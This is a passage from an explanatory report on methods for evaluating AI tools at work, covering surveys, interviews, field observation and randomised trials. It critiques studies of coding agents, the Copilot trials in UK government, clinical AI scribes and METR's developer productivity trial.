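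Of the eight possible answers to the productivity question, one is for getting less done, one is for no significant change, and six are for getting more done, from 0–20% up to more than 100%. An engineer whom Claude slows down by 5% has to tick the same box as one whom it slows down by half. People also use the range of options as a clue to what is normal. In *Response Scales*, Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985) asked Germans how much television they watched each day. The share who reported more than two and a half hours was 16% when most of the options were for short times and 38% when most were for long times.

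Staff answer the same productivity question about the present and about 12 months earlier. Any growth in reported productivity could therefore come from a change in the tool, a change in how people remember the past, or a belief that things must have improved. Asking the question twice, a year apart and each time about the present, would remove the reliance on memory, though people might still answer out of politeness.

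The hardest survey question is what share of a person's work with Claude nobody would have done otherwise. The question is reasonable because METR's transcripts include optional work, but respondents can't answer it from memory. They have to guess what a whole team would have done without Claude.

### METR's survey of speed and value

METR tried to improve on questions of this kind in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The largest groups were 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked respondents how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced. It defined value as whatever the person, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

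Speedup and the increase in value can differ greatly because people do different things once they have AI. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends four of them using AI to make a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The researcher spends the other 36 hours on ordinary work at the usual speed. Doing the whole week's work without AI would take 156 hours, so the researcher could truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website is worth as much to the project as eight hours of ordinary work, the week produced the equivalent of 44 hours, or 1.1 times the usual value.

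The answers fit this pattern. The median respondent reported a threefold increase in speed, while the median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected an even wider gap. The same people answered both kinds of question, so a sample of enthusiasts doesn't easily explain why the speed figure was higher than the value figures. The sizes of the figures themselves are much less certain.

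In its questions about value, METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire as a replacement. METR designed the third question, about a fraction of value, so that answers would be roughly the inverse of those to the first. Someone who would have needed two months instead of one should have answered about a half. The answers differed noticeably from this pattern, which suggests that some people came up with a new figure for each question instead of converting a single estimate.

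METR also scored responses for anomalies, such as work activities that added up to at least 150% of a person's time. It removed only 10 of 359 respondents, although about two-thirds had at least one anomaly flagged. Even consistent answers could be systematically wrong. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Programmers in METR's timed trial that year believed they had made a similar gain, about 32%, but their estimates were about 40 percentage points too high.

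METR gives several other reasons for caution:

- **Few people answered.** About 2% of those whom METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. People who had thought a lot about AI, or had unusual views on it, may have been more likely to finish. METR paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each.
- **METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.** METR leans weakly towards the view that they knew about its earlier findings and corrected their estimates. They may also have corrected too much, or do work on which AI helps less.
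- **The highest estimates looked doubtful.** METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold increase on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more and had too little information on another two. The last did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, which METR thought was better described as a gain in speed or quantity.

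METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains among their employees. Managers and researchers may have a better view of what a team delivers, but a manager who approved the purchase of an AI tool has a reason to think it was worth the money.

### What interviews find

In a survey, people mostly respond to possibilities the researcher has thought of. Interviewers can ask follow-up questions, so they can find problems they didn't know to ask about. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. All the participants used agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and most had been programming for seven years or more. The researchers let them explain what oversight meant to them instead of giving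 them a definition.

The developers described four forms of oversight:

- *A priori control* means limiting the agent before giving it a task. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- *Co-planning* means agreeing on a plan with the agent and dividing the job into small parts. Some developers wrote the crucial piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted.
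- *Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent and stopping it if necessary. Participants rarely did this.
- *Post hoc review* means checking the result, by reading the code changes, running tests or asking another model to assess them.

The first two would be hard to see in the usual log measures. A developer who spends 20 minutes on instructions that prevent a mistake may never have to interrupt the agent, so a count of interruptions would make that developer look inattentive. The interviews also give reasons for interruptions. One participant found that correcting an agent midway didn't get it back on track, so he would stop it, change the prompt and start again.

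Developers also explained why the same person might supervise closely in one project and hardly at all in another. One approved every line of code in serious work because colleagues would ask him how it behaved. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. An analyst who counted auto-approvals without knowing the purpose of each project would treat these two situations as the same.

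Reviewing someone else's code is slow, and developers often had to review it all again after the agent fixed one fault, so they took four shortcuts. Some judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. When working with an unfamiliar programming language or library, some trusted the agent, and one felt more confident if two different agents gave similar answers.

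The remaining shortcut was to treat passed tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer thought that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to look at the code. This works only if the tests cover everything that matters, which is hardest to guarantee when the agent writes them. For example, an agent working on benefits software might wrongly conclude that every client can deduct the cost of travelling to medical appointments, then write a test that checks whether every client gets the deduction. The code would pass even though both it and the test were wrong.

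Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can read. They may be right that there is too much to read, but whether a shortcut is acceptable depends on how many errors it lets through, and people can't report errors they didn't notice.

The study also cannot show how common any of these habits is. The researchers recruited professional contacts and asked them to suggest other participants. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, partly because confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The four forms of oversight also partly reflect the interview plan, which covered what people did before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge this and call the structure an organising device. The finding about real-time monitoring may already be out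 of date. When working on important software, participants usually gave agents jobs that took a minute or less, whereas Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude could work on its own for hours.

### Asking about one incident

Dhanorkar and colleagues asked mainly about habits, for example how developers tested an agent's output. A person may answer such a question by describing what they think a careful developer ought to do. The *critical-incident technique*, which the psychologist John Flanagan set out in 1954 after wartime research with American aircrews, reduces this risk. The interviewer asks for one specific event in which something went notably well or badly, and then goes through it in order. For a coding agent, the questions might be:

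1. Think of the last time you had to undo something the agent had done. When was it, and what were you working on?
2. What had you asked the agent to do?
3. What was the first sign that something was wrong?
4. What did you do next? Did you consider doing anything else?
5. How did it end, and did anyone else have to deal with the consequences?
6. What would have helped you notice sooner?

Asking about "the last time" something went wrong discourages people from choosing their best story and lets the interviewer compare the account with the log for that day. It also helps to ask about a success, such as the last time the person stopped the agent before it did any damage, because the same check may have worked in one case and failed in the other.

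A collection of incidents shows how things go wrong, and sometimes what to fix, but not how often those problems occur. People remember dramatic events better than minor ones, and an overseer can describe only the errors that were eventually discovered. An overseer who can describe ten mistakes they caught may still catch only a small fraction of all mistakes.

### Interviews run by AI

Human interviewers can rarely talk to more than a few dozen people. Anthropic (2025) built a tool, Anthropic Interviewer, to interview many more. Anthropic describes three stages. First, researchers set the goals and edit an interview guide that Claude drafts. Claude then conducts each interview, adapting its follow-up questions to the answers. Finally, Claude and the researchers look for themes in the transcripts.

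In the first test, published in December 2025, an AI system interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. The group included 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 creative workers and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdwork platforms, where people do small online jobs. It warns that they may have answered differently because they knew an AI system was interviewing them about AI. Nearly 98% rated their satisfaction with the interview at 5 or more out of 7, though politeness may have raised the ratings.

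Anthropic compared what people said in interviews with how people use Claude. In the interviews, 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation, where it works with them on a task, and 35% as automation, where it does the task directly. In an earlier analysis of Claude conversations, 47% of tasks involved augmentation and 49% automation. Anthropic says people may exaggerate their own part in the work, but also notes that the two groups consisted of different people and that users might rework Claude's output after the conversation ends. If they do, the interviews are more accurate than the conversation logs, which miss that later work.

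The percentages also count different things, since 65% is a share of people and 47% is a share of tasks. If everyone used AI collaboratively for 55% of their tasks, all of them could truthfully call collaboration its main role, yet only 55% of the logged tasks would be collaborative. The gap between 65% and 47% therefore can't measure how inaccurate people's accounts are.

The next round was far larger. In one week of December 2025, the tool interviewed people in 159 countries and 70 languages, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Claude read the 80,508 interviews and rated each person's productivity gain from 1 to 7. The average was 5.1, or "substantially more productive". On this scale, 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and the other five points all represent gains, much like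 the options in the staff survey.

The interviewer hadn't asked directly about much of what Claude later inferred. For 42% of people, it was unclear whether they had become more productive. Only 3% reported no change or a loss, so about 55% described a gain, or 95% of those who mentioned the subject. The Decoder points out that the participants were volunteers with personal accounts, and that people who use AI on their own are more likely to report new abilities than people whose employer gave them the tool. Eighty thousand interviews can reveal a problem that 17 would miss, but the share of people who mention something still doesn't measure how many experience it.

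Anthropic's 2026 Economic Index Survey asked people directly what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were systematically higher than the share of tasks in their occupations that Anthropic had seen people do with Claude. The two figures measure different things, since AI may be able to do a task that nobody has given it. Anthropic adds that few people do every task in their occupation and that the survey reached heavier users. In the same survey, 68% reported learning more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as anyone else. Their skills could still be declining, as Anthropic acknowledges.

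Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), published in December, is the most recent study and combines a survey, AI-run interviews and usage data. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) reports that time spent using Claude had almost no relationship with well-being, while people who felt in control of their use tended to be more satisfied with life. Anthropic concluded that how people approached AI was more closely linked to well-being than how much they used it.

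This comparison favours the first explanation. Feeling in control and feeling satisfied are both self-reports from the same person, so a cheerful person might score high on both, whatever their use of AI. Usage time came from logs, which mood can't affect in that way. Only 28% of participants completed the follow-up, and people who had cut back on Claude dropped out more often, as the news site Diario TI reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Among those who stayed, average confidence in their own abilities fell slightly, from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, but the study can't show what happened to those who left.

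## What does watching people at work add?

People can only describe the parts of their work that they have noticed and remember. An observer can record what they miss or forget, and can compare what they believe with what happens. Since 2016, staff on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a tool that scores the risk in each report. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a call screener who told a researcher that the allegations in a report did not affect the score. The screener then ran the tool again on a case with newly added allegations and saw the score rise. An interviewer would have had no reason to doubt the screener's original claim.

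### Four ways to watch

Evaluators mostly use four methods, often in combination.

| Method | What the observer records | Time needed | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | What a person does, in order, with times | A shift or clinic session per person, sometimes months | How long each step takes and what happens away from the screen |
| Contextual inquiry | The same, plus answers to questions asked in the workplace | A few hours per person | Why the person took a particular step |
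| Thinking aloud | The person's running commentary on a task | About an hour per person, plus analysis | What the person noticed, expected or misunderstood |
| Screen recording | Everything on the screen, often with sound | The length of the task, and at least as long again to watch it | The exact order of events, which a second person can check |

Kawakami and colleagues used contextual inquiry, in which researchers act as apprentices learning the job. The researchers held their questions while a screener was on the phone and asked staff to think aloud when deciding what to do with a case. Two visits within two weeks produced about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews. Screeners took 32 calls while researchers watched, but only seven led to a recommendation that involved the tool's score. Two supervisors made 14 decisions with the score in an hour and a half, so an evaluator with only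 a day on site would learn more about decisions by sitting with supervisors.

Thinking aloud works well for tasks that people do alone. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 developers use coding agents for 45 minutes each over Zoom, then interviewed them for half an hour. The commentary records doubts that people would have forgotten by the next day. But talking takes attention, and people who have to explain each step may take more care than usual.

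Screen recording is the easiest method to use at a distance. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), researchers recorded participants' screens and voices while they tried two tasks with commercial AI agents, and had them turn off their cameras so that nobody else would accidentally appear. But a screen recording misses what happens off the screen. In Allegheny County, for example, staff discussed puzzling scores with colleagues across an open office, even though the official procedure assigned each case to one screener and one supervisor.

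### Problems behind good accuracy figures and tidy records

One of the first field studies of a medical AI system took place in Thailand, where Google was testing software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a specialist to read their photographs. The software could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes and was more than 90% accurate, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months to find out what happened when the nurses used the software.

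Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images for low quality. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes looked healthy. Some nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours of a morning.

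The accuracy figures showed little of this. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients in the Thai national programme, reports an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. A log could have recorded how many images were rejected, but not that the room was too dark or that the patient would lose a day's work. The observations also led eye specialists to start reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, so that a rejection no longer meant an automatic referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

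In Allegheny County, the tool scores each report from 1 to 20, and a supervisor must go through an override process to close a case with a score of 18 or more without an investigation. Using only the records, researchers had already found that staff were good at overriding mistaken scores. They suspected that staff were using information the tool lacked, but the records weren't enough to confirm it.

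Kawakami and colleagues saw staff weigh the tool's score against what they knew about a family. Several earlier reports about a family tend to raise its score, but a screener who had spoken to the people involved might conclude that two separated parents were reporting each other out of spite. Another screener set aside a parent's criminal record because it was more than a decade old and the parent had evidently started a new life. Staff also ran the tool with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected the score. Someone reading the logs could easily mistake these experiments for corrections.

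The records had also made some workers appear to agree with a score when they didn't. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode high scores, and several workers felt pressure not to do so "too often". Some said they sometimes accepted a score against their own judgment. The researchers couldn't see this pressure and learned about it through conversation, but they were talking to workers they had just watched use the system.

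### Why correct text was not enough

Researchers can also do the job themselves, a method called *participant observation*. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students spent 14 months as junior analysts in a university's security operations centre, which watches the university's network for intrusions. Each automated alert produces a ticket, and an analyst decides whether the alert is a real attack. The students found that analysts spent much of their time copying values from one system into another. The students built an AI agent that gathers the evidence and drafts a report, and in the last four months experienced colleagues could choose to use it.

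In the first four weeks, the analysts used the agent on only three tickets. The information in its drafts was correct, but the analysts were used to putting screenshots from their security tools in their reports, and the agent gave them only text. A usage log would have shown the low use but not the reason for it, and an evaluator might have guessed that the drafts were inaccurate. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which was sensible because a language model can invent the result of a lookup.

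On May 28, the researchers set up ordinary software to take a screenshot of the page behind each lookup and attach it to the draft. Analysts used the agent on another 105 tickets by the end of July, and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them. In the last four weeks of the recorded period, the agent handled 47.9% of the centre's tickets.

Three tickets are too few for a proper comparison, which is also muddied by two other changes. Analysts learned to write their own instructions for the agent, and the researchers later revised its standard report layout. The explanation is still convincing because the analysts had told the researchers what was missing before the researchers added it. But a screenshot proves only that a lookup took place, and the agent can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

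Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts reused at least part of the agent's text on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. They often had context the agent lacked, such as that students at a university commonly set up network tunnels that would look suspicious elsewhere. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the agent had made it up. These findings are encouraging, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets, so the researchers would probably not have known if analysts had filed other made-up details without questioning them.

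### Timing the work

The same study provides weaker evidence on time saved. Logs recorded how long analysts took with the agent, but the analysts estimated their own times without it. One analyst estimated that closing a ticket by hand took 8 minutes if it was routine and 20 to 30 if it was complex. With the agent, that analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket and reported saving ten. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30–50% for the three heaviest users. The baseline could have been firmer if the two students had timed the tickets they closed by hand.

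An observer with a timer can measure how long work takes. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, a study at Singapore General Hospital, which had built a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Time stamps in medical record systems often record how long a note was open, including time when the doctor was doing something else. Tan and colleagues instead put trained observers in the consultation room. Nine clinicians each worked one clinic session with the tool and one without, no more than two weeks apart, for a total of 169 consultations.

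With the tool, average documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient, or 15%, and the share of the consultation that clinicians spent looking at the patient rose from 69.6% to 77.1%. However, total time per patient was 13.7 minutes without the tool and 13.2 with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The tool would probably disappoint a hospital that bought it to see more patients, but it might satisfy one that wanted doctors to give patients more attention.

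A simulation found a much larger reduction in documentation time. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that it fell from 36.3% of a primary care visit to 11.2%, a reduction of 69.1%. The Singapore averages work out at about 39% of the total time per patient without the tool and 34% with it, so the starting points were similar. Some of the difference may come from definitions, because Tan and colleagues counted all the time clinicians spent at the computer, including waiting for the draft and copying it into the medical record by hand. They also required clinicians to finish their notes during or just after each consultation, so they couldn't measure any saving in work that doctors would otherwise take home.

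### From notes to data

Observers can record times fairly consistently, but they may disagree about whether a caseworker "checked" a chatbot's answer. One might count a glance at the official rules and another might not. Researchers therefore write a *coding scheme*, a list of categories with definitions and examples. Two people apply it separately to the same material and compare their results using Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance that Hicke and Tomlinson used for their labels.

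Suppose two observers watch recordings of 50 chatbot answers and decide whether the caseworker checked each one.

| | B: checked | B: did not check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: checked** | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| **A: did not check** | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| **Total** | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agree on 42 answers, so $p_o = 0.84$. Observer A chose "checked" 30% of the time and observer B 34%, so the agreement to expect by chance is

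$$p_e = (0.30 \times 0.34) + (0.70 \times 0.66) = 0.564$$

and kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.84 - 0.564}{1 - 0.564} \approx 0.63$$

Now suppose checks are rare. Both observers see a check in one case, each sees one in four cases where the other doesn't, and neither sees one in the other 41. They still agree on 42 of the 50 cases, but kappa is only 0.11. The 84% agreement comes almost entirely from cases where neither saw a check, and the observers hardly agree on what a check looks like.

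Banstola and colleagues followed this procedure with 30 codes, such as "text used verbatim" and "recommendation overridden". Two researchers coded 30 tickets separately, settled their differences and refined the definitions. They then coded the other 78 separately and agreed on 2,322 of 2,340 yes-or-no decisions (99.23%), for a kappa of 0.965. This is very high, partly because many codes needed little judgment, such as whether an analyst had kept all the screenshots. The code for an invented fact applied to only one of the 108 tickets, so the overall kappa is almost no guide to how reliably the two would recognise another. Two coders can also get a high kappa while making the same mistake, which is a particular risk when they come from the team that built the tool.

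Kappa is less useful when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Kawakami and colleagues began with no fixed list of codes. Two or three people coded each participant's material, including at least one who had observed or interviewed that person, and they resolved disagreements by discussion. They then grouped 1,529 codes into 380 themes and combined those until they had four. Huang and colleagues also relied on discussion, but after the first two sessions each coder took half of the rest, which saved time but gave less protection against one person's misreading.

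### How far to trust what observers see

People may behave differently when someone is watching (the *Hawthorne effect*). Huang and colleagues concluded that professional developers keep coding agents under control, and nine of their 13 participants carefully reviewed every change the agent made. But these developers knew that researchers were recording them. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed admitted to skimming code and trusting tests, which may be closer to what people normally do. Three of Huang's participants, all working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the agent's code even with a researcher present. That observation is more persuasive because being watched would normally make people review code more carefully.

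Tan and colleagues observed each clinician both with and without the tool, so any general effect of being watched would largely cancel out. The effect wouldn't cancel out if clinicians made a special effort to look at patients when using the tool. Long stays also help, since few people can keep up a performance for 14 months. Researchers can also compare what they saw with logs from days when nobody was watching.

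A small sample is less of a problem for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance of seeing it at least once among 13 randomly chosen people is about 95%. If it affects one in fifty, the chance is about 23%. But few field studies choose people at random. Huang and colleagues found 12 of their 13 participants through their own networks, and Tan and colleagues chose experienced users whose schedules fitted. Watching more of each person's work doesn't fully make up for these limits. The 169 consultations in Singapore came from only nine clinicians, two of whom showed no reduction in documentation time.

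Observers may also see what they expect. In the Singapore study, they knew when a clinician was using the tool, and their hopes could have affected how they judged eye contact. Tan and colleagues decided that a second observer would be too intrusive, so they couldn't measure whether observers agreed. Their one outside check was a patient survey, in which 11 of the 18 patients who had also been observed thought the doctor had focused on them more. It is safer to have someone who doesn't know the study's purpose code a recording, or to use blind scoring, as evaluators of Microsoft's Copilot did for some observed office tasks.

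Getting access to a workplace can be the slowest part of a study, with approval sometimes taking months. Banstola and colleagues needed permission from an ethics board, consent from the staff and a confidentiality agreement with the centre. The agreement prevents them from releasing the tickets and logs, so outsiders can't repeat the coding. Kawakami and colleagues note that public agencies rarely let researchers in. The Singapore hospital avoided a formal ethics review by classing its study as quality improvement, a quicker route that is mainly open to organisations evaluating themselves. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners at the NIST workshops repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies. An organisation that can't wait can ask a few volunteers to record their screens for a day, then use the recordings to decide where a longer visit would be worthwhile.

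## What happens when several methods are applied to the same tool?

In late 2024, 12 British government organisations gave 20,000 staff licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams and PowerPoint. (This is not the Bing chatbot that Hicke and Tomlinson studied.) The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) covers the whole trial. Two participating departments also published their own evaluations: the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The three teams used different methods to study the same tool in similar offices within a few months of each other.

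| Evaluation | Evidence | Comparison with non-users | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 7,115 survey responses, dashboard data on 14,500 users, five focus groups | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Department for Work and Pensions | Surveys of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, 19 interviews | Regression on survey answers | 19 minutes a day, averaged over eight tasks |
| Department for Business and Trade | Dashboard, 300 diaries, 13 interviews with users, 11 observed sessions | Six non-users in interviews, five in observed sessions | Between 1.3 hours saved and 0.6 hours lost per use, depending on the task |

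### What the minutes count

The cross-government figure comes from one survey question. Users picked a range for the time Copilot saved them each day, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The evaluators took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and got an average of 26 minutes a day. They calculated that this would add up to 13 working days a year, but they couldn't find out what people did with the time.

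The people who answered were probably keener on Copilot than the average licence holder. Only 2% of them had never used it, while the dashboard showed that about 20% of licence holders hadn't used it in the previous 30 days. The two measures aren't identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the average saving across all 20,000 licences was below 26 minutes.

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to avoid asking people to imagine work without Copilot. It asked users and non-users how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, then used regression to compare the two groups, controlling for job, grade, age and attitude to AI. The estimated saving was 19 minutes a day, with a 95% confidence interval of 17 to 22.

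That estimate depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. When the evaluators controlled only for jobs and personal characteristics, the saving was 10 to 12 minutes, and it rose to 19 when they added interest in AI. The department suggests that enthusiasts may spend longer on these tasks anyway, so comparing them with less interested colleagues understates the time Copilot saves them. This is possible, but, as the department acknowledges, users had to recall their initial interest after months with the tool, and a good experience could have changed what they remembered.

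The 19 minutes is also an average across the eight tasks, not a total for the day. The separate estimates range from 9 minutes for meeting summaries to 26 for finding information, and they add up to 155 minutes, which would mean Copilot saved people more than two and a half hours a day. When the department asked users directly, only 30% reported saving more than an hour. Applying the Government Digital Service's midpoint method to those answers gives about 37 minutes. The 19 minutes is therefore not comparable with the Government Digital Service's own figure of 26 minutes.

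The regression's estimates of time saved are also suspiciously similar across tasks. They are 19 minutes a day for scheduling meetings and 15 for data analysis or coding, although interviewees in the same department said Copilot struggled with complex data in Excel. One plausible explanation is that users and non-users worked differently or answered the survey differently, and that the estimates include some of this difference.

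### From two hours saved to a slower, worse analysis

The Department for Business and Trade used the most varied methods. Microsoft's dashboard showed that 64% of the department's 1,000 licence holders used Copilot in an average week, and about 30% on an average working day. The average user took 72 actions over the three months, or just over one per working day. The cross-government adoption rate was higher, at about 80%, mainly because a single use in 30 days was enough to count.

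For the diary, the department asked licence holders to record every use of Copilot during one week in November. It received 300 usable diaries (a 32% response rate) describing 1,424 uses. For each use, people gave the hours the task took and the hours they would have expected it to take without Copilot. They also said whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence.

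The evaluators used the last two answers to correct the time savings. For example, an analysis that took one hour with Copilot and would have taken three without it was first counted as two hours saved. If the person discarded the output, or did the analysis only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted it as one hour lost.

They then watched people do four tasks with or without Copilot. In each session, people either analysed data and made a slide, or compared two reports and wrote an email about the comparison. One researcher ran the session, and another scored the anonymised work from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot. The table compares these results with the diary figures. For "Summarising reports", the diary figure is from the closest category, summarising research.

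| Task | Diary: hours saved per use | After deducting unused outputs | After also deducting extra tasks | Observed time: users / non-users | Accuracy: users / non-users | Quality: users / non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 25:01 / 20:33 | 1.5 / 2.7 | 1.5 / 2.7 |
| Slides | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10:47 / 18:30 | 1.5 / 5 | 1 / 2 |
| Summarising reports | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 12:37 / 41:34 | 4 / 2.5 | 4 / 3 |
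| Writing emails | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 07:30 / 07:43 | 4.3 / 4 | 4.7 / 3.5 |

For data analysis, most of the reported saving disappears once the evaluators deduct work that people did only because they had Copilot. Counting these extra analyses in full would exaggerate the saving, as with the optional work in METR's transcripts, but deducting them treats them as worthless.

The observed sessions make even the remaining 0.6 hours look doubtful. Copilot users took about four and a half minutes longer than non-users to analyse the data, and their work was less accurate. In the diaries, however, people reported being satisfied with at least 74% of their data-analysis uses. They may have been doing easier analyses, or they may not have noticed the mistakes.

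Copilot users finished their slides almost eight minutes sooner than non-users, although the diaries had shown no net saving. But their slides scored 1.5 for accuracy, against 5 for non-users, so an evaluator who only timed the task would recommend the tool for the work it harmed most. Copilot users did much better on report summaries, taking less than a third of the time and scoring higher on both accuracy and quality.

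All these comparisons are fragile because so few people did each task. Three users and three non-users did the data analysis and slides, and three users and two non-users did the summaries and emails. The department published only averages, which hide differences between individuals. Two non-users who took 23 and 60 minutes on the summaries would have the same average as two who both took about 41. If Copilot made no difference to speed, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three users were slower at data analysis than all three non-users, so even the clearest possible result would be weak evidence. The scores also include an average of 1.5, which three whole-number marks can't produce, so either the assessor gave half marks or one person's work is missing.

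A rough formula gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of completion times and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. If the standard deviation were 10 minutes, detecting a difference of 4.5 minutes would take about 79 people in each group.

The department advises caution about the observed tasks, but it overstates how well they agree with the diaries. It concludes that the two followed similar trends, and that this suggests bias had little effect on the reported savings. By its own account, however, the results for two of the four tasks conflicted with the diaries, and 11 people are too few to show that bias was small. The sessions are more useful as a warning that Copilot may make data analysis and slides worse, which the department could test properly.

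The department didn't publish a total saving per day, but its averages allow a rough estimate. Multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of recorded uses gives a little under an hour per diarist per working day before the deductions, and about 25 minutes after them. The second figure is close to the cross-government 26 minutes, but this may well be a coincidence, because the Government Digital Service made no such deductions. Both figures also come from people's own estimates and could share the same bias.

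Interviews raised a further doubt, because users described saving time but colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any gain in productivity. Some users spent the time on more strategic work, others on training or a lunchtime walk. Not all of these produce more work, though they may all be good uses of time. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, but it had collected little data on the question. Its value-for-money analysis was still under way when *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) summarised the findings in September.

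### METR's trial of early 2025

None of the British teams randomly assigned people to do a task with or without Copilot, but METR ran a randomised trial of AI tools with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Most participants used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do. It remains important as a test of how well people judge their own speed.

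The trial worked as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and broke up anything that would take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task.
4. They did the work while recording their screens, and reported how long it took, including changes after a colleague's review.
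5. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

The researchers measured the percentage change in average completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Across 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work take 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder, so the researchers used the developers' forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

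Developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. On average, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI took them 119 minutes with it, and they believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%. The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down, because they would still have been badly wrong if it had added only 2% to their time.

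The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They could also say how long they had just spent on a task, and the researchers used those reports for the main result. In a check on part of the data, the researchers excluded recordings whose length differed from the reported time by more than 20%, and they found a similar slowdown with alternative measures of time. The developers made mistakes when they had to compare their work with work they hadn't done, and the cross-government survey and the departmental diaries required the same kind of comparison.

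The recordings show that developers with AI spent less time writing code and looking for information, but they also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, and somewhat more time idle. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might make the same hour feel shorter. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the team's work didn't fully explain the gap.

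Counting lines of code would also have been misleading. When developers could use AI, they produced 47% more lines relative to each task's forecast length, but took longer to finish.

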